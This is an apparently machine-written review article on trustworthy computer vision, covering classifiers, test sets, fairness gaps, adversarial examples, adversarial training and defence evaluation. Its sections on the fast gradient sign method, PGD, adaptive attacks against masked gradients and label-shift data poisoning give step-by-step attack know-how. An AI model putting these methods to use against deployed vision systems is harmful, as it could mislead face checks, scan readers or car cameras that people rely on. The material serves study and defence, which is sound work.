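# Trustworthy computer vision: robustness, fairness and explanation since 2015

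## What computer vision systems do and what it means to trust one

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. It is used in face checks at borders and on phones, in software that reads medical scans, and in cameras that help steer cars. Researchers have long compared these systems by a single measure, the share of test images they label correctly. Research on trustworthy computer vision studies what else must be true of a system before people rely on it. Most of this work concerns robustness (whether a system still works under attack or in new conditions), fairness (whether it works equally well for different groups of people) and explanation (whether people can tell why it gave an answer).

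### From pixels to a label

A digital image is an array of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture for Stanford's computer vision course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), uses the example of a colour photograph of a cat, 800 by 600 pixels in size. Each pixel holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for the strength of red, green and blue, so the computer receives 1,440,000 numbers and nothing else. When the camera moves, all of these numbers change, but the picture still shows a cat. There is no obvious way to write a program by hand that recognises a cat from the numbers, so modern systems learn from labelled examples instead.

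A classifier is a function that takes the array and returns one score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a small dataset that researchers use constantly, has ten classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels and so consists of 3,072 numbers. The simplest classifier for it is linear:

f(x) = Wx + b

Here x is the image as a list of 3,072 numbers, W is a table of weights with ten rows and 3,072 columns, and b is a list of ten constants called biases. Together, W and b contain 30,730 adjustable numbers.

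The lecture includes a toy case with three classes and four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9 and the ship score is 60.75 (Li and colleagues print 61.95 because they left out the ship's bias of −1.2). The classifier outputs "dog" because it has the highest score. If the picture shows a cat, the weights are bad and training has to change them.

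Training needs a measure of how badly the weights perform, called the loss. The usual method first turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Scores of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog become roughly 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. The loss for that image is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the image shows a cat, the loss is 2.04, and it would fall to zero if the model gave "cat" a probability of one. The loss for the whole training set is the average over its images.

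The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats this many thousands of times. A deep neural network chains many linear layers together with a simple non-linear function between them, and may have millions of weights or far more, but the procedure is the same. One can also hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows which pixels would raise the loss fastest if changed slightly. Many attacks on classifiers start from it, as do some heat maps intended to explain a classifier's answers.

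### What a test set measures

A program that stores its training images and their labels can label all of those images correctly, so a low training loss is little evidence that a program will work on new images. Engineers therefore divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set that they should use only once, at the end.

The best-known example of this arrangement is the part of ImageNet used for a yearly competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they built it. The version in use from 2012 has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers queried search engines for each class name and its translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed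 the object. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. They collected the validation and test images by the same method as the training images and divided them at random.

Because of the shared method and the random split, test accuracy estimates how often the model will be right on further images from the same source. With 100,000 test images, the standard error of this estimate is at most 0.16 percentage points. Test accuracy offers no guarantee about images from another source. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, point out that classical theory on how models perform on unseen data typically assumes that those data have the same distribution as the training data.

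*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) was, by its own account, the first paper to report a lower error rate than a human's on ImageNet, but it warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general. An answer on ImageNet usually counts as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses, and by that rule a trained human annotator made errors on 5.1% of a sample of 1,500 test images. People made most of their errors on fine distinctions, such as those between the 120 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes, and on classes they did not know were on the list.

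### Beyond one label per image

Many applications need more than a single label. Object detection requires drawing a box around every object that belongs to a listed class and naming its class. The ImageNet competition included a detection task with 200 classes. Segmentation marks which pixels belong to the road, the tumour or the pedestrian. COCO, a standard dataset for both tasks, began with more than 328,000 images in which annotators had outlined 2.5 million objects.

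A newer type of model learns from captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which its developers trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for a text. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and text belong together and less similar when they do not. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the phrase whose list is most similar to the image's. The developers tested this on over 30 existing datasets without training on their labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. Because CLIP's training data is so broad, it is hard to define a test set "from the same source".

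Multimodal assistants join an image network to a language model so that a user can ask a question about a picture and get a free-text reply. Scoring the reply requires a correct label to compare it with and a judgement about whether the words are right.

### What average accuracy leaves open

A model's accuracy on a test set of collected images does not show how it will perform on images an attacker chooses. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, the image has up to 3^3072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits, and hardly anyone could see the difference between them. A test set of 10,000 images is far too small to cover these variants, so a model may classify the original image correctly and an identical-looking variant incorrectly without any effect on its test accuracy.

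An average can also hide poor accuracy for one group of people. Suppose a system labels 95% of 10,000 test images correctly, and 1,000 of those images show members of a minority group. The system could make 300 of its 500 errors on those 1,000 images. Its accuracy would then be 70% on them and 97.8% on the rest. Computing these two figures requires a test set that records each person's group, but ImageNet's labels name only objects.

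Trust also depends on why a model gives an answer. If boats appear on water in both the training and test images, a model that recognises water will score well on boats. In 2011 the ImageNet organisers added a task in which algorithms had to draw a box around the object as well as name it, to test whether an algorithm had learned the object's appearance or its surroundings. Tiny changes to an image can cause classifiers to make errors, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded from these errors that even classifiers with excellent test results are not learning the true concepts behind the labels.

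Each of these gaps has its own literature. The landmark for robustness is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, December 2013), which made networks misclassify images by changing them in hardly perceptible ways. Theorists still study the effect, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits the 2013 paper with the first empirical observation of it. An early landmark for explanation is the class activation map, a heat map of the regions behind a class score, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* introduced in December 2015. The landmark for fairness is Gender Shades, the 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that classify faces by gender.

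### Trustworthy and trusted

A system is trusted if people rely on it. It is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance for a stated use. *Trustworthy AI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites dictionary definitions of trust as a "firm belief" in the reliability of someone or something, and of "trustworthy" as worthy of that belief. Either can exist without the other. Passengers may rely on a face-recognition gate that fails too often for some of them, and a radiologist may ignore a scan reader that is reliable.

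The words "for a stated use" matter because we can judge whether a system is trustworthy once we know what it is for. Liu and colleagues define trustworthy AI as systems that bring benefits "with no threat or risk of harm", a standard that no system in a moving car could meet. A face matcher that wrongly accepts one stranger in 100,000 may be good enough for a phone, where the few strangers who try it get a few attempts. If the police use the same matcher to compare one photograph of a suspect with a database of a million other people, it will return about ten innocent people.

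Persuading people to trust a system is therefore different from making it deserve their trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) reviewed 65 papers on "appropriate trust" and distinguished that goal from enhancing trust. For example, a persuasive explanation attached to an unreliable scan-reading system would raise trust and do harm.

### How much of the field works on this

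Huang, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Principles*, tried to measure how much attention computer vision pays to trustworthiness. They collected 19,375 papers from ten years of CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, the field's three main conferences. They counted a paper as related if its title or abstract contained a word from a fixed list and its full text used words from the list more than 20 times. That left 1,162 papers, or 6.0%. For a stricter count, they used software to extract the 20 most characteristic phrases from each of these papers and kept the 533 papers with at least one phrase that matched the list. The number of papers grew in most categories, fastest after 2018. Work on the subject has continued since then. CVF's *Systematic Trust in AI Models* (2025), a workshop at ICCV, included a paper on social bias in CLIP.

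Robustness received 31.2% of the attention in the related papers, fairness 31.0%, safety and security 13.2%, and transparency 8.9%. Huang and colleagues compare these shares with figures from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who read 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found that 73 of them (86.9%) mention transparency. On the face of it, vision researchers neglect the principle that guideline writers mention most.

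The word list makes the vision shares rough. It includes "bias", "discriminate" and "robust", which all have technical senses unrelated to ethics. "Bias" can mean the constant b in a linear classifier, and "discriminate" can mean to tell two classes apart, which is how the title of the class activation paper uses "discriminative". "Robust" often describes a method that tolerates noise or stray measurements, and one of the seven topics that Huang and colleagues extracted from the stricter pool links the word to noise and outliers. Another topic links "transparent" to tracking and to estimating an object's pose. They take this as a sign that users need explanations of those tasks, but some of the papers may be about see-through objects such as glass. The second filter does not solve the problem because it uses the same list. The list also omits "adversarial", "attack" and "explanation", so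 it can miss relevant papers.

The comparison with the guidelines is also flawed because the two sets of percentages are calculated differently. A single guideline can mention every principle, so the percentages from Jobin and colleagues add up to far more than 100, while the vision figures are shares of one total. Jobin and colleagues counted 444 mentions across their eleven principles, and dividing each principle's mentions by that total makes the two sets of figures roughly comparable.

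| Principle | Share of 84 guidelines that mention it | Share of all 444 mentions | Share of attention in vision papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 86.9% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| Justice and fairness | 80.9% | 15.3% | 31.0% |
| Non-maleficence (in vision: safety and security) | 71.4% | 13.5% | 13.2% |
| Privacy | 55.9% | 10.6% | 5.8% |
| Robustness | not a separate category | – | 31.2% |

Measured this way, the tenfold gap for transparency shrinks to less than twofold. It shrinks further if robustness is excluded, since the guideline study has no such category. Transparency then makes up about 13% of what remains in the vision papers. The guideline study's transparency category is also broader, because it covers disclosure and communication as well as explanations of how a model decides. A low share at vision conferences does not necessarily mean that researchers elsewhere neglect the subject.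 *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, and found that topics related to explanations were consistently common and had recently grown.

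## Why small changes to an image can flip a model's answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs although the correct answer has not changed. To state this exactly, take an image x whose values lie between 0 and 1 and which a classifier f labels correctly. Let δ be a list of changes, one for each number in the image. Then x + δ is an adversarial example within a budget ε if it meets three conditions:

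- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the change is small by some chosen measure of size.
- The correct label of x + δ is the same as the correct label of x.
- f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), so the classifier's answer has changed.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) notes that attackers in computer vision usually also have to keep every value of the altered image, x + δ, between 0 and 1. Otherwise a simple check of the pixel range would expose them.

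A norm is a measure of size, and two norms are the most common in this research. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, every number may move by up to eight of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could change one number by 0.5 or all of them by about 0.009.

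The norm and the budget limit what an attacker may change. A full threat model also includes the attacker's goal and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "plane" for a picture of a dog. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and read the answers. A later section covers attacks on physical objects and multimodal assistants, which have different limits.

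### Noise, rubbish images and poisoned data

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe a classifier as dividing the space of all possible images into regions, one for each answer. In most directions the nearest border is far from a typical image, so random noise changes the answer only when it is very strong. An attacker looks for the few directions in which the border is very close and a small change is enough.

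Classifiers also give confident labels to images that show nothing. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* calls these "rubbish class" examples. It tested a deep network on 10,000 images of random noise after training it on MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. These errors are not adversarial examples in the sense defined above, because a noise image has no correct label to preserve.

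An adversarial example is an input image altered to cause a model to make a mistake, without any change to the model itself. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training images, which leads to errors on unaltered test images.

### Two attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the model's weights and y the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and changes each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds a final step that clips the values to the valid pixel range. The sign is the right choice for an ℓ∞ budget because each value can change by the full ε regardless of the others. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead scales the gradient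 to length ε.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the one-step method produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for perturbation budgets between 2 and 32 on the 0–255 scale. Making the budget 16 times as large made little difference to the error rate, probably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss further away.

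Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, in this way:

1. Choose a random starting change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
3. Move every number by 2/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
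4. Set any total change larger than 8/255 back to 8/255. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten moves.

Without the projection, ten moves could shift a pixel value by as much as 20/255. A targeted attack lowers the loss of the target class instead of raising the loss of the correct one. If PGD fails on an image, another attack may still succeed, so people who test defences use a suite of attacks.

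### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly. After these examples were discovered in 2013, some had speculated that the networks were too irregular, with pockets of wrong answers scattered between the right ones. The paper's argument begins with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input numbers.

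Consider a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that the weights for one class have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs. The attacker raises each number by 1/255 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 1/255 where the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, by 0.01/255 on average, and the total is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

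The smallest change an ordinary image file can record in a pixel value is 1/255 of the full range. If changes of this size across the image raise a class's score by 5.9 and the other scores stay the same, the odds of that class are multiplied by about 366, enough to lift its probability from 1% to 79%. In general, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises a linear score increases that score by ε·m·n, where m is the average weight size and n is the number of inputs. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is ε however large n is, so for the same m and ε, an attacker can move the score further on a larger image.

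Random noise of the same size moves the score much less because most of the individual changes cancel out. With 150,528 weights of size 0.01, randomly raising or lowering each input value by 1/255 typically moves the score by 0.015, almost 400 times less than the attack.

Deep networks are not linear, so the argument also assumes that they behave almost linearly near any given image. The paper argues that this is to be expected because engineers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. As evidence, it reports that the one-step attack on MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, raised the error rate to 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a deep network. The changes were visible but left the digits readable. As the researchers increased the step size, the network's scores changed linearly over long stretches, and the wrong answers filled broad regions instead of small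 pockets.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the central premise of that explanation. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at creases, and the study located the creases along straight lines leading away from an image. The original image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and there were significantly more creases in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The study concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation.

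I would not go so far on this evidence alone, because a path can cross many creases and still climb steadily.

The linear account also fails to explain why PGD works better than a single-step attack. If the model were truly linear, one step along the sign of the gradient would be the best possible attack, and nine more steps would gain nothing. Small changes that add up therefore explain much, but not all, of the effect.

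### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different design or different training images. Because of this property, called transfer, an attacker with only black-box access can build a substitute model, make an adversarial example that fools it, and send that example to the real target.

According to the linear account, networks trained for the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a change that lines up with one network's weights also lines up with another's. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested this by attacking a deep network and running two simpler models on the altered images. When a linear classifier and the deep network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a highly nonlinear model, whose units respond only to inputs near particular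 points, the figure was 54.3%. The paper acknowledges that its hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes.

### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

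- **Useful features**, which agree with the label on average: E[y·g(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- **Robustly useful features**, which still agree with it after the worst allowed change: E[min over δ of y·g(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- **Useful, non-robust features**, which predict the label on unaltered images but fail the robust test for every γ ≥ 0.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues from three premises. First, ordinary image datasets contain non-robust features that help predict the label. Second, training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people notice it. Third, a small change to the image can reverse a non-robust feature while leaving intact what people look at. If all three are right, an adversarial example exploits a feature the network was correct to learn, given how its developers trained it.

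To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network and chose a wrong target class for each training image. They altered each image slightly until the network classified it as the target class, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

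| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result with fixed targets is more informative because every training image of a dog has the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible content would give test dogs that label and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for real images.

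A companion experiment removed non-robust features from the training images, keeping only what an adversarially trained network responds to. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks to a substantial degree. Another network, trained on a control set built from a standard network, had good accuracy but almost no robustness. Both were trained the same way, so the difference came from the images.

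This account attributes transfer to shared features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Attacks built for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

### Objections and examples without useful features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the alterations had also carried faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on provably robust features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so part of the 63.3% may come from robust features. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which does not match the original paper's CIFAR-10 result.) With fixed targets, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. The objection weakens the random-target result in the table but not the fixed-target result, which is more important.

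*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raised a different worry, that the new network merely copies the old one, which is known as distillation. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It could still be copying useful features, which is what they claim happens.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that carry no useful features. He attacked one network while requiring ten others, trained for the same task, to keep answering correctly, which steered the attack away from patterns that all the networks had learned. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, his attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for PGD. But his examples transferred to a newly trained network in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1%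 for PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, a network trained on his examples scored 2.5% on ordinary test images, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples.

Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile features in the data. The model had to tell black images from white ones, with some pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel. For a deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped the answer on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so overfitting caused the weakness here.

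Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases. They claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable, which is compatible with Nakkiran's results. Those results do rule out the stronger reading of the title of Ilyas's paper, that every adversarial example is a feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

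Researchers also disagree about what these features are and how useful they are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions their usefulness, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from truly useful features alone.

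The relabelling experiment can be adapted to poison training data. Nakkiran points out that the class names are interchangeable, so the result still holds if one shifts all the labels back by one class. Every training image then has its correct label and an invisible alteration, but the trained network gives a systematically wrong answer, such as "bird" for a cat, 43.7% of the time.

### Features that share the same space

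Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 explains this sensitivity by how the network represents features. A layer with n units has only n fully independent directions, but it can represent more than n features if few are active at once, which researchers call superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images because the network learns to suppress weak signals. But an attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with one target feature, so that their effects on it add up. This sum has the same form as the one in the linear example, with features in place of pixels.

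In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, makes networks vulnerable to small input changes. They used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Increasing superposition generally increased vulnerability, apart from a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition, so each affects the other.

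Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real ImageNet network is less direct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into many features, few of which are active at a time. In the last stage, unaltered images activated 126 features on average and PGD examples 351, while one-step examples activated only 128. The autoencoder also reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Nobody can yet adjust superposition in a real network to test the effect on its robustness, and they accept that other causes may contribute.

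*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. It also argues that correlations in the data constrain how features overlap, so networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps and similar weak points, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this work to the features account by finding that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. In a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those. If the same is true for real images, dropping non-robust features would also improve reconstruction, so the better reconstruction of robust networks does not show that superposition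 is the root cause.

### When the change alters what the image shows

A computer can easily check two of the three conditions in the definition, the size of the change and the model's answer. A person has to check the third, that the correct label has stayed the same, but in practice researchers usually choose a small ε and assume the label hasn't changed.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when this assumption fails. They looked for small changes that alter the class human viewers see in an image but leave the model's answer the same. They call the result an invariance adversarial example. It fits a broad definition of an adversarial example as any input designed to make a model wrong, but not the definition above, because the correct label has changed and the model's answer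 has not.

Researchers used a program to alter 100 MNIST digits. For each digit, it searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and made the original more like that image without changing any pixel by more than a set limit, the ℓ∞ budget. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, 37% of the program's changes and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

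The researchers then tested a model with a certificate, a proof that for 87% of test images no change within 0.4 could alter the model's answer. On the program's 100 images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original answer even for images that had become different digits.

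Training for robustness made this failure more common. With a budget of 0.3, the program had changed the label people gave to 21 images. An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these, and a network adversarially trained for that budget agreed on none. The sample is small, but the trend also appeared when the researchers trained a series of networks against progressively larger changes. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the failure, because MNIST's digits are centred and cleaned. In such data, even the number of bright pixels helps to predict the digit 8, and large changes don't remove that cue.

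A better norm would not easily solve the problem, because finding an ideal one is as hard as solving the recognition task itself, as Tramèr and colleagues prove. Under an ideal norm, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every image correctly, by giving each image the label of the nearest example.

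The problem also affects the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their most robust network and showed people the images that had fooled it. From this small study they estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels and that people would score around 90% on the benchmark. The benchmark keeps the original labels, so it marks a network wrong for changing its answer even when people would change theirs too, and therefore understates the network's robustness. On MNIST, keeping the original labels had the opposite effect, crediting a certified model with answers that people would reject.

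## Adversarial training and the testing of defences

The most widely studied defence against small changes is to train on them. In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked versions of its own training images, which keep their original labels. Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), as a minimum over a maximum:

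min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ that most raises the loss J for an image x with label y. In the outer part, the engineer looks for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average (E) over the training images. With a budget of zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so engineers approximate it with an attack. Apart from one refinement to the loss, the recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 repeats this cycle:

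1. Draw a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled training images.
2. Attack each image with ten steps of PGD, using the gradients of the network as it currently stands.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and compute the network's loss on them.
4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

Training generates a new attack against the updated weights for the next batch, so resisting the old attack is not enough. With the attack, each cycle takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

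### Weighing clean accuracy against stability

The refinement is TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). The min-max formula has no separate term for unaltered images, so it gives an engineer no direct way to decide how much clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly) to give up. TRADES adds one:

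J(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The KL term penalises any change in the probabilities under attack. Because it does not contain the label, it rewards stable predictions even when they are wrong.

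The number β sets the weight of the KL term relative to the ordinary loss. Suppose that, in a task with two classes, network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 under attack, while network B gives it 0.7 and 0.65. A's ordinary loss is 0.105 and its KL term is 0.226, while B's are 0.357 and 0.006. With β = 1, A has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.36. With β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues chose, B has the lower total, 0.38 against 1.24. A high β therefore favours a network with less confident but stable predictions over a confident one whose predictions change more under attack.

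### Defences that only hide the gradient

Anyone who proposes a defence has to test it by attacking it, but a failed attack is weak evidence that the defence works. PGD may fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or because the gradient gives no useful search direction, a problem called gradient masking.

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 raises its measured robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack, without making it any more robust. The highest score stays the highest, so the classifier gives the same answer to every image and every adversarial example still works. But a correct class that led by 1.9 points now leads by 1,900, and a computer rounds its probability to exactly one. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so PGD stays where it started.

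Published defences have masked gradients in less obvious ways. Some round the pixel values first, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Others change the input at random, which makes the gradient noisy. An attacker who knows that a defence uses rounding can run the image through the real rounding step but compute the gradient as if that step were a smooth function, a technique known as BPDA. An attacker who knows that a defence uses randomness can average the gradient over many draws. Attacks designed for a particular defence are called adaptive attacks.

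Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Talluri's survey of how researchers test defences, *AUTO-ART* (2026), lists all seven as broken, though one only partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen more and broke them all, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. This suggests that designers are poor judges of their own work, but Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the count doesn't show how often published defences fail.

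One popular later defence adds noise to each image and has a generative model remove it, in the hope of removing the attack too. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that this defence's robustness collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples enough of the random draws.

Training can also mask gradients by accident. Using one attack step instead of ten would avoid most of the computation in adversarial training, and it works for small perturbation budgets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 61.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained this way with a budget of 4/255. With a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy was 84.89% but robust accuracy was 0.00%, because the network had learned to resist only the single-step attack used in training. Li and colleagues, cited by Talluri, found that even TRADES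 masks gradients under some settings of β, batch size and learning rate.

### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

Adaptive attacks take skill, and each fits one defence, so their results are hard to compare. In 2020 Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

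- an untargeted version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary loss
- a targeted version that uses a ratio of differences between scores
- FAB, a targeted attack that looks for the nearest border between two classes
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. One of the attacks maximises a loss based on a ratio of differences between the model's scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 can make the gradients of the usual cross-entropy loss vanish, but it leaves this ratio unchanged, so the scaling doesn't block the attack. Square Attack, another of the four, doesn't use gradients, so it can expose models whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

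Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy in all but one, often by more than ten points. The choice of attack still makes a similar difference, as one network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* kept 51.31% accuracy against 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% against AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended models.

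RobustBench ranks 98 models on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Much of the steady rise in robust accuracy comes from training on synthetic images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), for example, used 50 million of them, a thousand times the size of the original training set.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
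| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Better Diffusion Models*, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

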